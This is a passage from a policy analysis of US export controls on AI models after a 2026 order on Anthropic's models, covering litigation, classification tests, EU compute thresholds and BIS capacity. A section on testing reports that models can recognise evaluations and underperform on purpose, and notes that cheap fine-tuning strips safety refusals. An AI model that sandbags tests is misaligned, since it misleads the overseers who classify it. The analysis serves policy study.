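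The question of equal standards mattered because Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But other companies were also under pressure. Mayer Brown describes another developer that announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first.

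The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as emerging technology. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said "is informed" letters do not require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). He also said frontier models were assessed elsewhere in the Commerce Department, citing its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

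That answers only part of the question. It explains how BIS handles letters under section 744.22, but the members had asked about the process for identifying emerging technologies, which falls under a different provision. If the order depended on that provision, the difference between a letter and a licence does not explain why Commerce could skip the process.

#### Legion's lawsuit

Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company calls the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argues that no later remedy could restore the competitive position it lost while the model was unavailable. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also says it had a contractual right to use Fable 5.

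Legion mainly argues that the order went beyond any power Congress had given the government. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Legion relies on the Berman Amendment and the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used it in February to strike down President Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion's focus on the government's authority makes sense because the 2018 act exempts BIS from the statute usually used to challenge agency decisions.

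No ruling in the case had appeared by early December 2026. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which left no restriction for a judge to suspend. Two 1990s encryption lawsuits also ended without a final ruling on the controls after officials relaxed those controls. Legion could argue that the dispute is still live because Commerce might send another letter at any time, but it would probably have to show more than a general risk of that happening.

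#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, that would settle much of the argument about access. It would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can control, alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Commerce Secretary would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

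This would cover Legion's developer in Toronto. It would also seem to cover the same developer in New York, since the server would be in Virginia. Officials would no longer need to argue that a prompt releases the weights.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, the last step listed in Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

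Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that Commerce does not yet have this power. That is a reasonable inference about what House members believed, but a court would give it limited weight because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot establish what Congress meant in 2018, and because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The bill would also leave the choice of models to the Secretary. It would require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but the committees could not veto them. This duty covers regulations, so it may not apply to a private letter about one company's product.

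### Controlling a product by name

An "is informed" letter lets officials control a model without having to define what they want to control. BIS spent pages of its 2025 rule explaining how to count training operations and treat distilled models, while Lutnick only had to name two products. Anthropic knew at once which models the order covered, and no competitor could change that coverage by publishing a better model.

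The letter also took effect immediately, without making public how to exploit the suspected weakness. This is useful when a model is already in use and officials believe an attack could come within days. Commerce could lift the restriction just as quickly, whereas the 2025 entry for weights stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the government announced that it would not enforce it.

The speed of the order made planning harder for everyone affected. Companies can look up what a control list entry covers and why, and can find the exceptions in the regulations. The 2025 entry, for example, came with an exemption for permanent foreign employees of American companies. Lutnick's first letter had no such exemption, and Anthropic's foreign staff had to wait two weeks for one.

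Identifying models by name also gives other developers no way to classify their own. A company with a model as capable as Fable 5 had no threshold to check it against and could not tell which feature to change. Even Anthropic could not have learned from the names alone whether a fine-tune of Fable 5 released under a new name would need a licence. If no licence was needed, a small update might have ended the control. Otherwise, officials would have needed some test of how similar the fine-tune was to the original.

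Restricting one company's model is also a problem when other companies' models have the same dangerous ability. If three companies offer models that can find the same software flaws and the government restricts only one, an attacker can switch to another provider, while the restricted company loses its customers. A published threshold can also be badly chosen, but competitors can at least see whether officials apply it to everyone. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks similarly complained that private letters were replacing transparent rules.

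Kessler defended the government's flexibility, telling the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing, under which developers could show models to the government up to 30 days before release. The threat of a letter gives companies a strong reason to take part, which makes the testing less voluntary. Anthropic's experience suggests that taking part offers limited protection, since the company had worked with the government on testing before it released Fable 5.

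Rasser proposes a permanent agency that could review a reported weakness within 72 hours and choose a remedy to match, from a software fix to a temporary restriction. It would have to publish written findings within 30 days, and its orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. This would keep much of the speed of a letter, but the agency would need far more staff than the existing AI standards center, which has roughly 30 people.

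Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could make a smaller change under its present rules by putting models of concern in the temporary 0Y521 series, as it did with software for reading satellite images, and publishing the technical limits for every developer to see. BIS would first have to decide which measurable features made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a concern.

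## How each test would classify a base model, a fine-tune and an agent

To publish technical limits for models like Fable 5, BIS would also have to decide which related products to cover. Tests from the earlier disputes lead to conflicting answers, which are easiest to see with one invented family of products.

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed base model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training took

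$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. The developer also sells three products based on this model:

- The chemistry model is a fine-tune for drug companies. The developer trained the base model on another 33 billion tokens of chemistry, which took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 0.08 percent of the original training.
- The small model has 20 billion weights. The developer distilled it from 2 trillion tokens of the base model's answers, and companies run it on their own servers for customer service.
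- The agent is a program of a few megabytes that searches papers, runs code and plans experiments. It contains no weights and calls the base model over a network.

A laboratory in Brazil wants all four. The developer would install the three sets of weights on the laboratory's servers. The laboratory would also run the agent program, but the agent would call a copy of the base model that stays in Virginia.

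Suppose US officials are worried about help with making toxic chemicals. The chemistry model gives the most help, and the agent gives nearly as much. The base model gives less when used alone, and the small model gives the least.

### Seven rules, four products

The table applies one sample rule for each test and shows whether the rule would cover each product. The last three rules assume that officials have already put the base model on a control list.

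| Test and sample rule | Base model | Chemistry model | Small model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition at export: AI model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended use: products intended for chemical design | No | Yes | No | Depends on the marketing |
| Principal function: products mainly for chemical design | No | Depends on the measure | No | Probably not |
| Numerical threshold: 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, counted as in BIS's 2025 entry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
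| Specially designed: items specially designed for the base model | Already listed | Unclear | No | Yes, unless a release applies |
| Controlled part: products containing the base model | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Named listing: the base model, by name | Yes | Unclear | No | No, but it may stop working |

No rule covers the chemistry model and the agent while leaving the small model alone, which is roughly what the officials want.

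#### The agent

The agent falls outside the weights rule, the numerical threshold and the controlled-part rule because the only thing that leaves the country is an ordinary program that nobody trained and that contains no model. If the developer shipped the agent and the base model together on one server, the shipment would fall under all three, although the laboratory would get the same answers.

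The "specially designed" rule covers the agent, because US export rules extend that term to software for use with a listed item. But the rule releases software that its developer knew was for use with both listed and unlisted items. Many agent programs let the customer switch models by changing a setting. A developer that planned for this from the start, and kept the records, could claim the release. An agent that works only with the base model would then need a licence that a more flexible and perhaps more capable agent would not.

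A named listing does not mention the agent but could still disable it. If the order also covers hosted access, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did, the Brazilian laboratory keeps the agent program but loses access to the model it calls.

Classification by intended use is also uncertain. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern, and that a customer may move a system from a low-risk use to a high-risk one. The developer might describe the agent in its brochure as a research assistant, without mentioning chemistry. An official would then need other evidence to classify it as a chemistry product, such as the developer's sales plans or the tools it chose to include.

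#### The chemistry model

The numerical threshold covers the chemistry model because its total is 1.201 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nearly all of these were inherited from the base model, so the threshold would also cover a fine-tune for writing poetry. If the base model had taken 9.995 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it would have been just under the threshold, and either fine-tune would have pushed the total over.

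The result of the principal function test depends on what the official compares. More than 99.9 percent of the chemistry fine-tune's training went into general abilities, and it can still draft letters, so by that measure it is a general-purpose model. But a drug company buys it for the chemistry, so a test based on why customers buy it would put it in the chemistry class.

Whether the named listing covers the chemistry fine-tune is unclear because officials would need a test of how similar it is to the base model, as they would for a renamed fine-tune of Fable 5. The same question arises under the controlled-part rule, but the case for coverage there is stronger if the developer ships the chemistry training as an adapter alongside an unchanged copy of the base model.

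If the laboratory already has the base model, the developer could send only the adapter, which would look like an accessory for a listed item. The "specially designed" rule would probably cover it. The complete chemistry model is a finished product, so its classification would depend on whether its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for whatever the list entry describes. If the entry describes only an amount of training, it contains no function for which the model's chemistry abilities could be responsible.

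#### The small model

The small model gives the least help with toxic chemicals, but the threshold still covers it. Training it took 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and generating the training text took another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. BIS's 2025 rule for distilled models also counted the base model's training, which brings the total to 1.22 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The small model's own training is about 0.2 percent of that.

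The controlled-part rule leads to the opposite classification because the small model contains none of the base model's weights. Neither rule measures what the small model can do, which is what matters to a government worried about toxic chemicals.

### The European one-third guideline

The European Union has a number for deciding when a modified model counts as new. Its AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model certain duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the company must have used more than a third of the original training computation.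 For the base model, that is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.2 \times 10^{26} = 4 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. If a drug company had carried out the chemistry training itself, it would have used one four-hundredth of that amount. To pass the limit, it would have to train the base model on more than 13 trillion additional tokens.

The European Commission uses a fraction because the same training data takes more computation on a larger model. A company training a large model on a modest amount of text could exceed a fixed limit, while a company with a small model could train on far more text without exceeding it. The fraction roughly compares the amount of new data with the original amount. The Commission accepts that few modifications are large enough now, but expects more to qualify as companies spend more on later training.

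If a modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Suppose the drug company uses 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the developer has told it the original total, this is well below the limit and the company does not become a provider, but if the developer keeps the total secret, the same training could make the company a provider.

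The result also depends on who does the training. The European Commission treats a developer's later training of its own model as part of that model's life, however much computation it uses. So the developer could add 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations without creating a new model, while a drug company that did the same would become the provider of a new one. A customer's training through the developer's online service falls between these cases. The Commission suggests that control of the weights, which the developer of a closed model normally keeps, may be an important factor.

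These distinctions suit a law about who must write documentation. If the original developer already has that duty, regulators lose little by exempting a small modifier. Even a modifier that becomes a provider must document only its changes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the limit is high and that most fine-tuning will not reach it. It adds that the guidelines apply only to the AI Act and are not legally binding.

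For export controls, it shouldn't matter whether the developer or a customer trained a model, because identical files give a foreign buyer the same abilities. If officials used the one-third guideline to decide when a fine-tune needs a new classification, the chemistry model would keep the base model's classification. That would be harmless if the base model already needed a licence. But if officials had cleared the base model for export after testing it, the chemistry model could be exported under the same clearance without anyone testing its chemistry abilities.

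#### Different totals for the same distilled model

The European guidelines also exclude the computation used to train a distilled model's parent, but they count the computation used to generate training data that is not public. The small model's total is therefore about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations under the European guidelines, compared with 1.22 × 10<sup>26</sup> under the 2025 American rule. The European total is below the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

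The computation used to generate discarded answers also counts. If the developer had generated five answers for every one it kept, producing them would have taken 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the small model would have crossed the European threshold. More careful selection might well improve the model, but the extra computation measures only how hard the developer searched for good answers.

The European Commission also allows estimates to be wrong by up to 30 percent. A developer that reported 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations might have used from 8.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup>. An export official who allowed the same error could not be sure that the base model exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. European regulators do not have this problem because the base model is far above their own threshold.

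### What a small fine-tune can change

Computation measures how much training a model received, not what it was trained on. Suppose 20 billion of a base model's 40 trillion training tokens, or 0.05 percent, were specialised chemistry. Training it on another 33 billion tokens of specialised chemistry would increase the total amount of training by less than a thousandth, but would more than double the amount of chemistry, to over two and a half times the original.

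Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities a model already has. Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but much of the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) cites removing safeguards as an example of a change that increases risk but uses too little computation to reach a threshold. In a 2023 experiment, Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. So few examples were enough because the model mainly had to stop refusing.

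Adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, according to *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. In 2025, OpenAI tested how much fine-tuning could add by training its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields.

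A small fine-tune is unlikely to turn a weak model into an expert chemist, but it may be enough to remove the safeguards from a strong model that already has that expertise. This is a reason to consider the starting model and the subject of the training before the amount of training. For the chemistry model, the useful facts are that it began as a very capable model and that its new data came from a sensitive field.

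Officials cannot yet predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for doing so and doubt that one will appear soon. They propose experiments that would fine-tune several models with a common method, in varying amounts, and measure the change in behaviour. If the amount of fine-tuning predicted the change, regulators could set a limit on that amount. The limit would apply only to the methods tested, because some methods achieve the same change with much less computation.

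### What agent software adds

Tools can make a large difference even though the weights stay the same. Developers have published scores with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40% | 53% |

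The tools included web search and the ability to run code. Some of the gain may come from looking up facts the model did not know, and perhaps occasionally from finding the answer itself. That makes the scores a poor measure of reasoning, but a foreign laboratory would benefit from a correct answer whether the model worked it out or looked it up.

An exam also understates an agent's advantage on tasks that require action. A model without tools can describe how to search a database or test a program, but cannot do either. The Brazilian chemists would have to carry out each step for the base model and give it the results, while the agent can repeat the cycle hundreds of times without them.

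The choice of agent program may matter less than having one at all. In February 2026 METR, a research group that tests AI models, ran the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and in its own simpler agent software. It found no clear advantage for the commercial products on its tasks. One likely explanation is that developers now train their models to use tools, so the models depend less on the surrounding program.

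In a 2023 review, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement as various additions to a model, including tools, better prompts and agent software. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase. If that held for the invented family, a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could, with the right tools, match one trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but its own training computation would still be under the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The estimates come from different benchmarks and from models that are now old, so the fivefold figure is only a rough guide.

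Controlling the agent program would be a weak response to these gains. If a simple program works about as well as a commercial one, the laboratory can quickly write its own as long as it has access to a strong model. It makes more sense to classify the base model after testing it with the tools a customer could easily connect.

European law divides responsibility in a similar way. The European Commission counts offering access through a programming interface as placing a model on the market, so the developer of the base model has duties for the model even if every customer reaches it through an agent. A separate company that built the agent would have duties for the finished system. Neither company's duties depend on whether the agent contains the weights. An export control could copy this only if the law let officials control hosted access, and whether US law does so is still in dispute.

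### Classifying by measured capability

Since computation doesn't measure much of this, several proposals would test what a model can do. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* recommends scoring models in four areas: attention and scanning, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It would rate the demands of each question, so that a model's score reflects the difficulty it can handle, and then combine the scores into a measure of generality.

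Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using the same four scores to decide whether a modified model is new. An official would add up the differences between the old scores, $C_i$, and the new ones, $C'_i$:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{4} |C_i - C'_i|$$

Suppose the invented models receive these scores:

| | Attention | Comprehension | Learning | Reasoning | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 0 |
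| Chemistry model | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Small model | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

The small model would count as new because it is much weaker, while the chemistry model would probably count as the base model. An official worried about toxic chemicals needs nearly the reverse classification. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that broad scores are unsuitable for detecting improvement in a few specific tasks. They prefer broad scores because European law defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform, which is a good reason in that setting but not in export control.

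#### Which questions to ask

The same study describes a narrower measure, which compares two models' answers question by question and corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. Suppose the base model gets 60 percent of a set of four-choice chemistry questions right, the chemistry model gets 90 percent right, and they give the same answer 65 percent of the time. Chance would produce about 55 percent agreement, so the score is 0.22. On general questions, both might get 90 percent right and agree 95 percent of the time, for a score of 0.73.

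The same two models therefore look quite different on one test and fairly similar on the other. An official who tested only biology and hacking might miss a change that a chemistry test would show. The measure also doesn't distinguish a loss of ability from a gain, so officials would still have to check which model did better.

A multiple-choice test may be the wrong kind of test, because someone trying to make a dangerous chemical needs help with a long series of practical steps, including what to do when one fails. Testing directly whether a model can give that help is slow and expensive, and the most realistic questions are sensitive. If officials publish them, developers can train on them and criminals can read them. Most exporters now classify their own products, which they could not do if the questions were secret.

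#### How hard to try

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The process of trying to bring it out is called elicitation, and a rule would have to say how much of it to do. Suppose the base model solves a difficult chemistry problem in 2 percent of its attempts. With one attempt, it will almost certainly fail. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

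$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The higher figure is relevant if a user can recognise the correct answer, for example by running a simulation. If testing each wrong answer takes a week in the laboratory, the lower figure is closer to the real danger.

Safeguards cause a similar problem. A model that refuses every question about toxic chemicals will score zero, but someone with the weights can remove the refusals. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from its systemic-risk class. That is the right approach for an export of weights, and testers should use a version without refusals. Safeguards stay in place when the model is hosted, so testers would also need to measure how well they work. The same base model could then deserve different classifications for exported weights and hosted access.

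#### When the model recognises the test

Testing is less reliable if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of both. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline and 50 percent for guessing.

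Recognising a test does not by itself lower a model's score, but the model can be misclassified if it then performs below its ability, either because someone trained it to or because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Safety tests are easier to fake than ability tests, because a model can behave well only while it is being tested but cannot solve a problem that is beyond it. A high score on a chemistry test is therefore still good evidence of ability, but a low score is less reliable evidence that the model lacks it.

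Fine-tuning can help expose hidden ability. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless a prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the full ability without the password. The researchers had created the weakness deliberately, so the method may not work as well on a model that underperforms for other reasons. It also requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, which a developer might be reluctant to give an outside laboratory.

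#### Computation first, tests second

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using computation as an initial filter to decide which models need closer evaluation. The EU's AI Act partly works this way. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has the most advanced capabilities, but the developer can submit test results to show otherwise. The European Commission can also give a model below the threshold the same classification.

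This would save officials from testing every small model and put the burden of proof on the party with the best information. But the filter may exclude the wrong models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes techniques, such as distillation, that increase a model's abilities while saving training computation. Under the European method of counting, the invented small model would fall below the filter and might never be tested, even if a later version became as good at chemistry as the base model.

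The chemistry model would reach the filter's threshold if officials counted the base model's training, but not if they counted only the fine-tuning, which took 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a hundredth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the American one. A second trigger could still cover it by requiring a new test for any fine-tune of a model above the threshold if the fine-tuning data came mainly from a listed field such as chemistry or hacking. The developer's records would show the subject, and a poetry fine-tune could be exported without another test. Removing safeguards can take only ten examples from no particular field, so that change would still go untested unless officials had already tested the base model without its safeguards.

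## Avoiding a classification, and the cost of checking one

If only models above a computation threshold need a closer test, developers have a reason to stay below it. A company may lawfully do so by training a smaller model, just as Nvidia could redesign its chips to fit the 2022 limits. But the EAR forbid false statements to officials and any action intended to evade the rules, so a company that leaves part of its training computation out of the total breaks the law even if nobody can detect the omission from the model file.

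### Seven routes to a lighter class

Suppose a government adopts a rule like the American one of 2025, which required a licence to export closed weights trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| Route | Evidence an official would need | Possible legal reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stop just below the threshold | The training total and the method of counting | A lower threshold for reporting |
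| Divide the training | Ownership records and the history of each contributing file | Aggregation of all contributing runs |
| Under-report the total | Chip records and training logs | Record-keeping, audits and penalties |
| Distil a larger model | The source of the training data | Counting the larger model's training, or a presumption |
| Publish the weights | Proof that anyone can download and share them | A licence or notice before publication |
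| Train abroad | The location of the chips and who directed the work | A foreign direct product rule or anti-circumvention clause |
| Offer access in place of a copy | Control of the servers, and account records | A control on remote access, if the law allows one |

Stopping at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is lawful, so an inspection would find no violation. Officials could add a second threshold at, say, 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above which a developer only has to file a report. Some developers might stay below that threshold too, but they would avoid only the report, not a licence requirement. Officials would also see from a cluster of reports at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> that the main threshold was influencing what companies trained.

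Dividing the work is harder to judge. Two subsidiaries could each take the same early version of a model, train it with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then average their weights, a technique called model merging. Neither run reaches the threshold, but together they total 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An aggregation clause would count every run that contributed to the final weights, whichever company paid for it. American banking law has a similar rule. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime.

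BIS used aggregation for chips in its 2025 rule. In most countries a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company and to shipments from all sellers combined. No seller could see what the others had shipped, so the buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit. Officials could compare that certificate with the sellers' records, but a developer that divides a training run may hold all the records itself.

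To identify distillation, the 2025 rule relied on the developer's own account of its data. Officials could instead presume that a small model was distilled if it scored far above others trained with the same computation, unless the developer showed where its data came from. The larger model's developer might have logs of the millions of questions used in the distillation. But the presumption would sometimes apply to a company that had only found a better training method, and the company might have to reveal that method to clear itself.

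Publication is easy to detect, but by the time an official finds the file, other people have copies. A developer might also pretend to publish, by posting the weights for an hour on an obscure page or under terms that forbid sharing, and then sell copies privately as "published" material. The present definition excludes material posted under such terms, because it requires that people be free to pass the material on. A minimum period of public availability would exclude material posted only briefly.

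A developer could also train a model to 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in Oregon, send the unfinished weights to Norway and double the total there. The file would be below the threshold when it left the United States. Tariff law allows the government to respond to this kind of move. In 2023 the Commerce Department found that several companies had avoided duties on Chinese solar products by finishing them in Southeast Asia, and it extended the duties to those goods. A similar rule could cover weights finished abroad if the same company directed both stages.

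Customers can move as well. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models pushed users toward foreign and open-weight models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and a Japanese laboratory advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have trained its model long before the order, so the order influenced at most the timing and marketing of the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Much of that growth probably came before the order too. The Japanese laboratory's advertisement is better evidence for their argument, because it shows that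 at least one competitor expected buyers to care about export controls.

Officials may want developers to offer hosted access, but a developer could put the weights on a server in the customer's own building and call that a hosted service. To check this, an official would have to find out who held the encryption keys and who could copy the weights.

### Checking a training total

An official can estimate a training total from the hardware:

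$$C = n \times r \times u \times t$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $r$ is each chip's peak operations per second, $u$ is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and $t$ is the time in seconds.

Suppose a developer reports 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while purchase records and electricity bills show that its 30,000 H100s ran for 120 days. At an average of 40 percent of their peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.23 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would put the model over the threshold. At 32 percent, they would have performed 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about what the developer reported. Both speeds are plausible for a large training run, so the number of chips and the dates are not enough to determine whether the model is over the threshold. The developer may also have used some of that time for failed experiments or for serving customers.

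Better logs would narrow the range. Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights it was training, and the developer would keep its data and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick chips at random, match their fingerprints to the declared run and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they produced the recorded weights. If a fraction $p$ of the chips did undeclared work, the chance that a sample of $k$ chips includes at least one of them is

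$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 1,000 of the 30,000 chips did undeclared work, a sample of 100 would include at least one about 97 percent of the time.

The system needs chips that keep accurate logs even when their owner doesn't want them to, and inspectors who know where all the chips are. The developer would also have to expose its most valuable secrets to the inspectors or to a machine that both sides trust. Researchers have already found ways to forge the records in proof of learning, an earlier scheme that relied on intermediate versions of the model. Without the system, officials would depend mainly on invoices, the developer's own logs and former employees.

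Exporters must already keep export records for five years. A record-keeping rule for models would have to start earlier, because a developer may finish training before it has any plan to export.

### When a government moves the line

Governments also reclassify products for reasons unrelated to what the products do, as the European Union's critics suspected when it put duties on computer monitors. In export control, the reason may be a trade negotiation. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, to stop those companies from buying through firms they partly owned. Less than two months later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China, which let the companies buy through those firms again.

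A government can also leave the item alone and reclassify the customer's country. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had changed the status of the United Arab Emirates and given the Emirati company G42 licence-free access to advanced AI chips. She cited concerns about Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures and the diversion of chips to China. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes the agreement with the Emirates as a way for an ally to invest in American chips under strong security conditions. The chips themselves did not change, so their classification cannot settle the disagreement.

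One safeguard would be to require officials to publish the technical finding behind each change. If they moved a model to a lighter class without a new test result, outsiders could at least see that there was another reason. This would not stop a government from bargaining, and diplomacy can be a legitimate reason to relax a control. Other governments can challenge a tariff change at the WTO, but a complaint about an export control would face the national security exception.

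### What BIS can process

BIS has grown mainly outside the offices that classify items and review licences. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) gives these figures:

| | 2013 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Funded positions, all of BIS | 403 | 585 (2024) |
| Export Administration, which handles licensing | 217 | 218 (2024) |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 (2024) |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023) |
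| Classification requests processed | 5,577 | 3,700 (2023) |

BIS processed about 114 licence applications per Export Administration position in 2013 and 174 in 2023. GAO also found that BIS had not done bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016, and that its workload figures left out how long each task takes. It is therefore hard to estimate how many AI models one officer could classify in a year.

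Most of the new money is for enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) proposed nearly tripling defence-related funding for enforcement from its 2024 level, to $158 million, and raising defence-related funding for Export Administration by 18 percent, to $41 million. Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that BIS asked for $450 million in total for 2027, up from the $235 million that Congress approved for 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee that the 2027 request would increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669. The request also included 38 more engineers and technical experts for Export Administration.

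The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* requires officials to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. In 2025 they processed about 30,500 applications, taking an average of 62 days each. Warren compared this with 38 days in 2023 and pointed to staff losses and to reports that Kessler was holding up applications to review documents. But the bureau reports an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the increase came before Kessler took office.

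That average covers only completed applications, so one that has been pending for a year does not raise it until BIS decides the case. This may help explain why exporters report longer delays. In a survey by the think tank CSIS, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to reply. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) cites industry data showing an average of 76 days for licences to export chips to allies in the first half of 2025.

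A bipartisan bill would require decisions within 90 days, more reporting to Congress and an audit of the process, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The regulations already set a 90-day limit, so the reporting and audit may matter more than the deadline.

BIS expected its 2025 rule on chips and weights to add only 800 submissions. At 29.6 minutes each, the figure it had also used for hacking tools, these would take all exporters combined about 395 hours. The estimate again leaves out the work of deciding what needs a licence, which here would include counting training operations, tracing generated data and finding out who owns a customer.

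### How many models there are to classify

Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known site for sharing AI models, reported more than 2 million public models after the number nearly doubled in 2025. That implies roughly 80,000 new models a month. The pace had been rising, and by 27 August 2025 developers had already added more models that year than in all of 2024 (AI World, 2025). By comparison, BIS's 3,700 classification requests in 2023 come to about 310 a month.

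Many of the new models are modified versions of older ones. According to a later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, developers added 180 to 210 models based on Alibaba's Qwen every day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, the Qwen family alone gains as many models in three weeks as BIS received classification requests in a year.

Export officials would have less work than these numbers suggest. The models are public, so US rules mostly don't restrict them, and about half have fewer than 200 downloads. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would exclude nearly all of them. Closed fine-tunes are harder to count because companies make them privately. But if developers made closed models as fast as public ones and one in a thousand needed a formal classification, BIS would receive about 80 extra requests a month, an increase of roughly a quarter.

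Delay also matters more for a product that changes quickly. Hugging Face cites research showing that users engage with an open model for about six weeks on average. The average licence review takes nearly nine weeks.

### Who should classify, and for how long
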